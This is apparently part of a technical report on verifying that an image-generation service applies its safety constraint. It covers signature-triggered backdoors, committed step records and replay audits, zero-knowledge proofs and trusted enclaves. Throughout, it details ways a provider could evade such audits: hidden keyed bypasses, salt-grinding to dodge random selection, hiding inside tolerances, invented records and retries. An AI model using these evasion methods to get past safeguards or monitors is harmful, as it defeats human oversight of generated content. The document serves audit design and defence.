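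A provider could also build in a secret way to turn off a safeguard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a mechanism can be impossible to find by sending requests. The proof covers classifiers. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The network performs well in all the bank's tests, but the company can slightly alter any application so that the network approves it.

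The construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

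The theorem assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, for any method of training a classifier, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through requests. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester construct new ones.

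The theorem shows only that such backdoors are possible, and it is not about image generators, but the idea carries over easily. A service could look for a signed string in each prompt and skip the step constraint when it finds one. An auditor without the key would never see the constraint fail for this reason, however many prompts they tried. The backdoor would not affect the rate claim for ordinary use, since ordinary users don't have the key, but the claim that the service applies the constraint to every request would be false.

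An auditor who can read the code has a better chance of finding a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check in this construction from someone who inspects the classifier, although even that person could not find an input that triggers it. They also built backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and training data, but only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, and under stronger assumptions. Whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large diffusion model remains open.

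Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alteration is. For an image service, rewording every prompt before it reaches the model would probably destroy a signature hidden in the text. The auditor would then need evidence that the live service rewords its prompts.

A dishonest provider that controls its own service doesn't need cryptography, because it can switch the constraint off for chosen accounts, and requests from any other account would never reveal this. The theorem matters more when an honest provider bought its model or safety classifier from someone else. The provider may then report that every test came back clean, while the supplier holds a key that gets harmful images past the safeguard.

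## Checking step records and replaying the sampler

To catch a provider that turns off its step constraint for certain accounts, the auditor has to check what the service did for real customers. The provider records every run and commits to the records before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. The auditor then reruns the requests it picked and checks the constraint at every step.

### The protocol

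Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a language model. Those customers have a similar problem, because the finished model doesn't show whether the company carried out every training step. Adapted to an image service, the protocol would work like this:

1. Before launch, the provider publishes hashes of the weights, the sampler code and the settings in the contract.
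2. For each request, the provider saves a record of the prompt, settings, seed, every intermediate state and its score, any corrections, and the returned image. It sends the customer a hash of this record as a receipt.
3. At the end of each day, the provider combines all the hashes into one and publishes it.
4. A public random number, drawn after publication, determines which requests the auditor will check.
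5. The provider hands over those records, and the auditor recomputes their hashes to confirm that nothing has changed.
6. The auditor reruns each request with the certified weights and code, compares the states with the recorded ones, and checks the constraint at every step.

Xia and colleagues' prototype worked on a 7-billion-parameter language model. In a random audit, it rejected a false report of how much one training step had changed the weights. Targeted checks also caught false loss figures and skipped steps. Nobody appears to have tested the whole protocol on an image service.

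### Hash commitments

The hash in step 2 is a *commitment*, which ties the provider to a record without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties that a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the record from it, and *binding*, so that the provider can't later present a different record that fits. A simple commitment is

$$c = H(\text{record} \,\|\, \text{salt})$$

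where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two strings end to end, and the salt is a long random string. Without the salt, someone with the weights could guess a customer's prompt and seed, recompute the record and see whether the hash matches.

To combine a day's commitments, the provider hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the last one is its *root*. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that one record is among a million, the provider needs to show only about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes.

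The random number must come from a source the provider can't influence. *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for networks of computers that run language models, derives it from the commitments after every computer has posted one. Changing a salt gives a new root and therefore a new selection, so a single provider could cheat this rule by trying different salts until the selection misses the faulty records. If a fair selection would catch the provider 95 percent of the time, the provider would need about 20 attempts on average. In Xia and colleagues' design, the selection also depends on a value that a public randomness service releases only after the provider has committed to its records. Their prototype used local random numbers instead.

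### A faulty record

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true in the first place. The auditor therefore has to check its contents. Suppose the provider hands over this record from the earlier brightness example, in which $\tilde h$ is the score plus the allowance and must keep at least 87.5 percent of its value at each step:

| | Recorded brightness | Allowance | $\tilde h$ | Lowest permitted $\tilde h$ |
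|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |
| After step 1 | 1.3125 | 0.6 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
| After step 2 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0766 |
| After step 3 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 breaks the rule. The value of $\tilde h$ is 0.8 − 1.20 + 0.4 = 0, but it should be at least 0.875 × 0.0875 = 0.0766. The sampler should have corrected the brightness to 1.1234 or less.

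The later steps pass because 87.5 percent of zero is zero. The final brightness of 0.80 is also within the safe set, so an auditor who checked only the output would find nothing wrong. But the sampler did not apply the certified rule, and the same fault could let another image end outside the safe set. The record must include the step numbers and allowances because a brightness of 1.20 would have been allowed one step earlier.

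The auditor can do this check without running the denoising network. But a provider could invent a series of states that satisfies the rule, such as 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. To catch this, the auditor runs the certified sampler for one step from each recorded state and compares the result with the next state in the record.

The auditor also needs the random noise from the original run to repeat it. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) points out that if one random-number generator supplies the noise for many images in turn, each image's noise depends on all the earlier draws. An auditor would have to repeat those draws to check one request. The paper gives each image its own seed and generator, and a provider that wants auditable records should do the same.

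### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of GPU and on how many requests it processes together as a *batch*.

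*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on six image models, four of them diffusion models. Repeating a run with the same GPU, software and batch produced images that were identical to the last bit. Changing the batch or the GPU changed almost every image, even with the same prompt and seed. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the two versions of each image, where 1 means identical.

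| Diffusion model | Alone or in a batch of eight or more, 16-bit | Alone or in a batch of eight or more, 8-bit floating point | Two types of GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.977 | not tested | 0.987 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.970 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 0.999 | 0.893 | 0.699 |
| HiDream-O1 | 1.000 | 0.686 | 0.913 |

Batching in 16-bit format barely changed FLUX 3 Klein's images, but switching to another GPU changed them a great deal. In the worst case for Qwen-Image-2.1, running the request in a batch turned diagonal stripes into a crosshatch. Many of the test prompts were for fine patterns, which are especially sensitive to small errors, so ordinary pictures may vary less.

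The record therefore has to include the GPU type, software versions, number format and batch size. It may not need to include other customers' requests in the batch, because changing only those left the image the same in most of the diffusion tests. The provider could also run each request alone, which would remove the batch effect but make the service slower. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for repeatable AI computation, requires all machines to use the same GPU architecture. Software that makes results independent of the batch exists for language models, but Conde and colleagues call this an open problem for image models.

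An auditor who can't reproduce the provider's setup exactly has to accept small differences, which an ordinary hash can't allow for. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus*, Kim, Isozaki and colleagues (2023) used *perceptual hashes*, which stay similar when images look similar. They generated about 1,000 subjects seven times each with several versions of Stable Diffusion on a mix of GPUs. They report that a majority vote among three machines could verify an image with more than 99.89 percent probability.

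This is an early image version of replay checking, but it compares only finished pictures. One of the hashes shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records which points are lighter than average, so it could miss a small harmful detail. In the most extreme cases Kim and colleagues found among honest runs, the pictures differed in their writing or in the colour of a fire engine.

### DiFR and shared seeds

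The most developed replay test with a tolerance is for language models. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check whether a service runs the promised model with the promised settings. A language model gives each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a score. A common sampler adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor has the weights and the seed, they can repeat the calculation and measure how far the provider's token falls short of their own:

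$$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_p + T g_p)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the random number, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The subscript $a$ marks the auditor's token and $p$ marks the provider's. If the totals are 5.02 and 5.00, rounding errors could explain why the auditor and provider picked different tokens, but if they are 5 and 2, the provider probably ran something else.

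More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that the test detected a model rounded to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Smaller changes, such as rounding only the model's stored working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

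The test needs several changes to work for images:

- A text reply contains every token the sampler chose, so DiFR needs no extra records. For images, the provider has to save the intermediate states.
- A state is a grid of numbers, so the auditor measures the distance between the recorded state and the recomputed one instead of a gap between two tokens.
- The recomputed step has to include the safety correction as well as the network's prediction.
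- DiFR averages over many tokens because a cheaper model affects all of them slightly. A missing barrier correction may affect only one step of one request, so the auditor should also look at the largest difference.

Nobody appears to have published such a step-by-step test for diffusion models. It could be more sensitive than comparing finished images, because restarting from each recorded state keeps rounding errors from building up over the run. The similarity figures from Conde and colleagues are for finished images, so they don't show how strict a per-step limit could be.

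### What a tolerance can hide

Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. The more kinds of hardware they accepted as honest, the more cheating could fall within the tolerance. For one model, the standard test could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor used the same setup as the provider, but could no longer do so reliably after they pooled honest runs from two types of GPU.

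For a step constraint, small errors can also add up. Suppose the auditor in the brightness example lets $\tilde h$ fall 0.05 below its limit at each step. A dishonest provider could use the full tolerance four times and finish with a brightness of 0.907, above the permitted 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.01, the final brightness could not exceed 0.775, because the example has some safety margin. The auditor should therefore apply the tolerance mainly to the network's calculations, allow little or no tolerance when checking the recorded states, and require the returned image to meet the final limit exactly.

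Steering methods have no such limit to check, so the auditor depends entirely on the rerun. If steering moves the state by 0.02 at each step and the tolerance is 0.03, the provider can skip the steering and every step will still pass. Over 28 steps, the missing steering could add up to 0.56. Averaging the differences between the records and the rerun over many steps and requests could reveal the omission, because missing steering follows a pattern that rounding errors don't.

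If the provider blames a mismatch on rounding, the method in *TAO* (2025) can narrow the dispute to a single operation inside the network, using a separate tolerance for each operation. A referee then has to check only that operation.

### A fairness audit with supplied trajectories

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit in which the provider submits trajectories together with their prompts, guidance scales, seeds, sampler settings and evidence of which model produced them. To save computing time, the auditor uses the trajectories to train a small model that predicts how masculine or feminine the person in the final image will look. It can then make predictions for other guidance scales without generating more images.

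The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts and eight guidance scales that were not in the small model's training data. In 18 of the 24 combinations, the error was within the usual range of random variation between samples. Predictions were 19.4 times faster, taking 0.259 seconds instead of 5.035. The researchers then audited the standard model and a version with StayFair, a method meant to make its output more balanced. The table shows how far the average masculinity score was from an even 0.5 at the worst guidance scale. The permitted gap was 0.10.

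| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468: violated | 0.162–0.263: violated |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506: violated | 0.338–0.439: violated |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168: inconclusive | 0.041–0.142: inconclusive |

These ranges allow for the limited number of samples but not for errors in the small model. Its predicted distribution differed from the real one by as much as 0.093, almost the whole permitted gap. The standard model's violations for lawyers and librarians are too large for this error to change the result, but a system close to the limit could pass or fail because of it.

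The audit also relies heavily on trusting the provider. The auditor is supposed to verify that the trajectories come from the stated model and settings, but Rahman and colleagues don't test a way to do this. They generated all the trajectories themselves, so the experiments included no dishonest provider. A real provider would generate the trajectories specially for the audit and could switch on its safeguards just for that. To verify a claim about a live service, the auditor needs to choose from records of customers' requests after the provider has committed to those records.

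### How many requests to check

If the provider skips the constraint on a share $q$ of requests, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Share of requests without the constraint | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

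The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many images the service makes, as long as it makes many more than the auditor checks. Rahman and colleagues measured five seconds per image, so rerunning 2,995 requests would take just over four hours.

The auditor must also be able to recognise a faulty record, which is difficult because a missing barrier constraint leaves most runs unchanged. The records should therefore include the safety score at each step. A provider that skips the whole safety calculation has no true scores to record, and the auditor can detect this in any selected record.

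A provider could instead compute the scores honestly and leave out the corrections. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 1,000 of them need a correction, and the provider omits it for 100. A random sample of 300 requests would have only about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of those 100. If all 100 are among the 2,000 requests with the most worrying scores, 60 random checks within that group would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

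Xia and colleagues used a similar method to decide which training steps to check. Their formula marked 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate as unusual, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps, which shows the method's main weakness. Compared with random checks, the method cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38 percent for skipped steps. Xia and colleagues also used the known positions of the faults to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor couldn't do. A provider can make a record look ordinary by reporting false scores, so the auditor should always draw part of the sample from all requests.

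### Invented records and missing requests

A provider could send a customer an unconstrained image and file a record of a separate, constrained run. A rerun would match the record, and the only evidence of the fraud would be that the customer's image differs from the recorded one. The customer therefore needs a receipt. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing system for language models, the provider returns a commitment with every reply. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user, then identifies themselves as soon as the reply arrives and demands proof that the provider ran the promised model. By then, the provider can no longer change what it committed to.

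A service with no step constraint could still pass the receipt check by trying again whenever its output filter rejects an image and recording only the successful attempt, which may satisfy the rule at every step by luck. A fixed rule for choosing the seed would prevent this. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) computes the seed with a keyed hash from the author's identity, the generation settings and some random bits. If an image service computed the seed from the request number, the prompt and a random number chosen by the customer, each request would have only one valid seed, so a second attempt with new noise would fail the check.

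Requests missing from the log are harder to detect, because random selection can only draw from existing records. If the provider leaves out 1 percent of requests at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 undercover requests will be missing. Customers can also check their receipts against the published root, but a customer who wants harmful images has no reason to report a missing receipt if the provider turns the constraint off for them. The auditor can compare the number of records with bills and processor use, but on a service that makes ten million images a day, these totals are unlikely to reveal a few hundred missing requests.

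### Privacy and storage

The selected records contain customers' prompts and any photographs they uploaded. Removing the account name gives little privacy if the prompt names someone or the photograph shows their face. The seed is sensitive too, because it can help an attacker work out the prompt, according to *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025). The provider should tell customers that an auditor may see their requests, and the auditor should examine the records in a secure room. Records of hostile requests may also contain images that are illegal to possess.

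The provider may therefore ask for the right to withhold some records, but even a few exceptions can greatly weaken the test. If the provider skips the constraint on 1 percent of requests and may withhold any two of the 300 selected records, the chance of catching it falls from 95 to 58 percent. An independent person should decide which records the provider may withhold, and the auditor should count any other missing record as a failure.

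Saving every state also takes a lot of space. In some recent models, the compressed version of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image has about 262,000 numbers, or half a megabyte at 16 bits each. A run of 28 steps has 29 states, including the initial noise, and takes up about 15 megabytes. At ten million images a day, that comes to about 150 terabytes. If the auditor selects what to check every day, the provider can delete the other states the next day.

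To use less storage, the provider could save the prompt, seed and settings, together with a 32-byte hash of each state. The hashes would take up only about 9 gigabytes a day, and the provider could recreate the states of any selected request. The recreated states would have to match exactly, because even a one-bit difference would change the hash. Conde and colleagues' exact reruns suggest that this is possible if the provider keeps the same type of GPU, software and batch size available until the audit is over.

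## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

An auditor needs the provider's weights and the customer's prompt to replay a request. A provider that doesn't want to hand these over can instead produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that an image came from a particular program without revealing the weights. Or it can run the service on trusted hardware that signs a statement about the code it is running, which is called *attestation*. Attestation is fast enough for a live service but requires trusting the chip maker. Proofs don't require that trust, but nobody appears to have published one for a complete denoising run.

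### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, as it would for replay. It then runs the sampler and feeds a record of the run into a second program, the *prover*, which produces the proof. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how the prover rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Matrix multiplications become many small equations, and functions that don't fit this form, such as exponentials, become lookups in a fixed table. The prover commits to every intermediate value of the run and must then show that these values satisfy all the equations.

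Checking billions of equations one by one would take at least as long as the original run. Most provers for large models therefore use a method called *sumcheck*, which reduces a long sum to a few random checks. Suppose the provider claims that four secret numbers add up to 17. The prover treats the numbers as values of a function, with $f(0,0)=3$, $f(0,1)=5$, $f(1,0)=2$ and $f(1,1)=7$, and extends $f$ to other inputs along straight lines.

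1. The prover sends the line $g(t) = 8 + t$, which is the sum $f(t,0)+f(t,1)$. The auditor checks that $g(0)+g(1) = 8+9 = 17$.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 4. The prover now has to show that $f(4,0)+f(4,1) = g(4) = 12$.
3. The prover sends the line $f(4,t) = -1+14t$. The auditor checks that −1 + 13 = 12 and picks another random number, say 10.
4. The prover uses its commitment to show that $f(4,10)$ really is 139.

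A prover that claims 18 has to send a false line in the first step, such as $8+2t$. Two different lines meet in at most one point. At $t=4$, the false line gives 16 instead of 12, so the prover must defend another false sum in the next round. It avoids detection only if a random number is a point where the false and true lines meet, and real systems choose from as many as $10^{76}$ numbers. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

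In practice, the prover computes the "random" numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so the auditor doesn't have to be present. Random masks hide the secret values that the proof would otherwise reveal.

The auditor still has to trust a few things. The proof is about the equations, so someone must check that the equations match the certified sampler. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), a general tool for proving neural network computations, uses public values that a group of people derive from a shared secret. If everyone in the group colluded to recover the secret, they could forge proofs. An auditor can prevent this by joining the group and deleting their own share.

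### What the proof has to cover

Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, give a formal statement of what a proof of a model's output should establish. Adapted to an image service with secret weights, it requires the provider to prove that it knows weights $\theta$ and a prompt $p$ such that

$$H(\theta \,\|\, s_1) = c_\theta, \qquad H(p \,\|\, s_2) = c_p, \qquad S(\theta, p, R) = I, \qquad H(I) = c_I$$

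Here $S$ is the certified sampler, including its constraint and decoder, $R$ is the randomness, and $I$ is the delivered image. $H$ is a hash function, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are salts, and the auditor knows the three values $c_\theta$, $c_p$ and $c_I$. Each part of this statement prevents a different way of cheating.

| Part of the run | What a provider could do if the proof left it out |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights and safety score | Prove a run of a different model |
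| Prompt and request number | Reuse a proof from a harmless request |
| Randomness | Try many seeds and prove only a run that passes |
| Every denoising step | Skip the constraint in the steps without a proof |
| The constraint's own computation | Add a correction of zero |
| Decoder | Prove a safe latent state and return a different picture |
| Delivered image | Attach the proof to another image |

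A stochastic sampler's randomness includes the fresh noise in each step. Wong and colleagues compute a separate random value for each step from one base seed and provide evidence that the value is correct. This doesn't help if the provider can choose the base seed, and one of the two routes in their protocol allows that. An image service would therefore need a fixed rule for the seed, as in replay.

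The constraint's computation can take a lot of computing power to prove. The barrier method calculates its correction from the gradient of the safety score. If the score applies to the decoded picture, the sampler has to run the decoder and then backpropagate through it. A provider might try to avoid proving these steps by proving only that each state satisfies the barrier inequality. But that proof would allow any correction, and the provider could pass with an invented series of states.

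The link to the delivered image can break without any wrongdoing, because many services resize or crop images before sending them. *ZK-IMG* (2022) describes a way to prove that one image is a transformed version of another. The proofs take as little as 7.5 seconds and cost as little as $0.48 per image, which is cheap for this field but more than most services could spend on every image.

### What proofs cost

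Proving one fine-tuning step of a language model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues' review. AI chips work with 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of up to about 256 bits. The prover also has to process every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one graphics processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

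Conway and colleagues (2024), in *opp/ai*, estimated the time and memory needed to generate a proof for Stable Diffusion. They first generated a proof for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which took about three minutes and 23 gigabytes of memory. They then counted the rows (the unit of size in that proof system) for four blocks of Stable Diffusion's denoising network, the U-Net, and scaled up the time and memory. They estimated that a proof for a single pass through the full U-Net would take about 17,775 terabytes of memory and 38,842 hours, or more than four years.

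This estimate depends heavily on how So et al. averaged their results. The four blocks needed between 33 and 4,250 rows per parameter, and the estimate uses the simple average of those four ratios. Dividing total rows by total parameters instead gives about 3,800 terabytes and 11 months. Either estimate rules out routine use, but the four-year figure is only a rough guess.

Provers have also become faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports generating a proof for a very small language model in about 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds for EZKL, the tool behind So and colleagues' estimate. The EZKL figure comes from an earlier published benchmark, so different computers may explain part of the gap.

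ZKTorch is a more useful guide because Chen and colleagues applied it to a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They used a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory.

| What ZKTorch proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on two tokens | 1,398 s | 63 s | 6.5 MB |
| SDXL: two text encoders | 1,248 s | 28 s | 1.2 MB |
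| SDXL: one pass of the U-Net | 44,127 s | 584 s | 72.9 MB |
| SDXL: decoder | 23,575 s | 392 s | 71.7 MB |
| SDXL: all parts once | 68,950 s | 1,003 s | 145.8 MB |

The SDXL proof took 19 hours and covered one pass of the U-Net, not a full sampling trajectory. The latent grid was 4 by 4 points, which decodes to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A normal SDXL image needs a grid of 128 by 128, which has 1,024 times as many points.

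A 50-step run with guidance needs 100 passes, because the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt at each step. At ZKTorch's speed, proving them one after another would take 51 days, even for the tiny picture and not counting the safety constraint. The auditor would then need about 10 minutes to check the proof for each pass, whereas Rahman and colleagues generated a complete image with an older model in five seconds. An auditor with access to the weights would do better to rerun the request.

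The most complete published proof for a diffusion model still appears to cover a single denoising step. Xia and colleagues' November 2026 review compares the resources that nine proof systems require but includes no diffusion model. Wong and colleagues argue that diffusion models suit their protocol, but their experiments use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

Several techniques could lower the cost for a sampler:

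- *Parallel proofs.* *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a language model and links them with hashes, so many computers can work at once. If a provider did the same for denoising steps, 100 servers like the one Chen and colleagues used could prove the 100 passes in about 12 hours. The total work would stay the same.
- *Reuse of weights.* In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the prover does part of the work for a weight matrix once and reuses it in later multiplications. A sampler uses the same weights at every step, so it could benefit more than most programs.
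- *Cheaper commitments.* *Artemis* (2024) found that recomputing the commitment to the weights inside the proof made proving 3.3 to 17.1 times slower with one common proof system, and proposes cheaper ways to tie a proof to committed weights.

Xia and colleagues also list one company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a language model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times faster per token than an established system on a model less than half the size. The claim comes from a company blog post without peer review, but if other researchers confirm it, estimates based on ZKTorch will soon be out of date.

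Number formats would remain a problem even with a faster prover. Chen and colleagues, like others in the field, replace a network's floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones before proving its computation. This hardly changes language models' benchmark scores, but Conde and colleagues found that tiny rounding differences can visibly change an image. The provider would have to deliver the image from the fixed-point version, because the hash of the floating-point image would not match the proof.

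*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) points out that a model can run normally and the prover can later produce one small proof for each pair of input and output. An auditor could therefore select requests at random, as in replay, and ask for proofs of only those. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related scheme, ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its training data and weights, and auditors can later ask questions about them and get answers with proofs. An auditor could use a scheme like this to test a secret safety score on their own pictures.

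Even that would be slow today. ZKTorch took 6,271 seconds to prove one result from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. If a model of that size computed the safety score, proving the scores for a 1,000-picture test would take about 73 days on one server.

### Proofs that cover only part of the run

Complete proofs take so much computation that some researchers prove only selected parts of an image model. *ZK-WAGON* (Ramakrishnan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides a proof of origin in the picture itself. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the proof covers a latent representation at the narrowest point of the autoencoder, the network that compresses and expands pictures. It doesn't cover any denoising steps, so a provider could remove a constraint on those steps and still produce valid proofs.

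The link between the proof and the image is also weak. ZK-WAGON computes a perceptual hash of the finished image, combines it with the owner's secret key, and stores the result beside the proof. The proof doesn't cover these steps, so the owner can attach a valid proof to any image. Checking the link requires the key, which would also let an outsider forge it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless write that the proof guarantees the image came from the given model.

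*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) links the proof to the image much better. It hides a pattern in the initial noise, based on the prompt, the seed, the model's name and the producer's secret key. The proof shows that the pattern follows from these inputs, and it includes a hash of the exact pixels, so nobody can move the proof to another image. Ko and Kim project that a proof takes 17 seconds. They tested the system on two diffusion models, but state that the proof "does not re-simulate diffusion". The model's name is only a hashed input, and the proof contains no evidence that the named model did the denoising.

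PP-Mark also checks only part of the pattern. Of 1,000 recorded positions, the proof opens 32, chosen by a hash. If 100 positions were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most

$$(1 - 0.1)^{32} \approx 3.4\%$$

With ten wrong positions, it would be about 72 percent. This is enough for a watermark, which needs most of its positions to be right, but not for a step constraint, where a single missing correction can matter.

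*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the parts of a language model's computation that fit easily into equations and treats the remaining values, called corrections, as given. As Liang, Li and colleagues acknowledge, the proof doesn't show that these values are right. A provider that handled safety corrections this way could prove that the sampler added the listed corrections at every step, even if all of them were zero.

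### Trusted hardware and attestation

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The computer's owner can start or stop the program inside but is not supposed to be able to read or change it. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a *measurement*, a set of hashes of the firmware and software that it loaded. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the certified software.

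Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for audits in which the provider and auditor don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the measurement together with the public key.
2. The provider and auditor each check this signature. The provider then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and test data. Neither can read what the other sent.
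3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The hardware signs a statement that binds the result to hashes of the weights, the code and the data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
4. When a customer uses the service, another enclave loads the weights and checks that their hash matches the log. If it doesn't, the enclave stops.
5. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

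The first four steps prevent the provider from preparing for the test questions or secretly running the audit on a better model. The last step matters most for a live service because it covers individual answers.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

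| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent, but running the model cost 2.2 times as much as without the enclave because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU, since these enclaves have no access to a GPU. The paper's introduction gives a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. With an enclave, the prices in the table give a ratio of 48. The accuracy is lower partly because the weights were compressed to 4 bits.

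An image service would need enclaves that include a graphics processor. NVIDIA's H100 offers this, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version for such processors to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a company paper, puts the H100's slowdown at about 15 percent, although its experiments were simulations. Memory could be a tighter limit. According to Schnabl and colleagues, these enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors in 2025, and the weights of FLUX.2-dev alone would fill most of an H100's 80 gigabytes.

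The measurement covers only what the hardware hashes. If the sampler reads its settings from a file outside the measurement, the provider can reduce the number of steps or switch off the constraint, and the hardware will sign the same statement as before. The auditor must check that the certified software either contains the settings or includes them in the data it sends to the hardware for signing. Attestation also doesn't reveal bugs, so the four-step run in which SGF never acts would still receive a valid signature.

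### A receipt for every image

A provider could run one server with an enclave for auditors and ordinary servers for everyone else. To support the deployment claim, each delivered image therefore needs its own receipt, signed inside the enclave. The receipt should contain:

- hashes of the delivered pixels and the prompt
- hashes of the weights, the safety score and the sampler code
- the step count, guidance scale and constraint settings
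- a random number from the customer, and the seed that the enclave derived from it

The customer's random number prevents the provider from sending an old image with its old receipt. It also fixes the seed, as in replay, so the provider can't keep trying until an image passes. The enclave can't easily prevent such retries on its own, because each session in Schnabl and colleagues' design starts with empty memory and so has no record of earlier attempts.

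If the service resizes or compresses pictures, it should do so inside the enclave before the hardware signs the receipt. This takes much less computation than a ZK-IMG proof. If a customer later converts the picture to another format, the new file won't match the hash, so the customer has to keep the original file with the receipt.

The receipts are useful only if someone checks them. The customer's software can do this automatically and report any image without a valid receipt as a breach. But as with replay, a customer who wants harmful images has no reason to report a missing receipt. If such an image is found later, the provider may deny that it came from the service, because without a receipt the image contains no proof of its origin.

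### Attacks on the hardware

Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack on enclaves. In a *side-channel attack*, the attacker infers secrets from external signs such as timing or power use. In an *active attack*, the attacker interferes with the processor while it runs. *Memory aliasing* makes two addresses refer to the same memory, which can let an attacker bypass the enclave's isolation.

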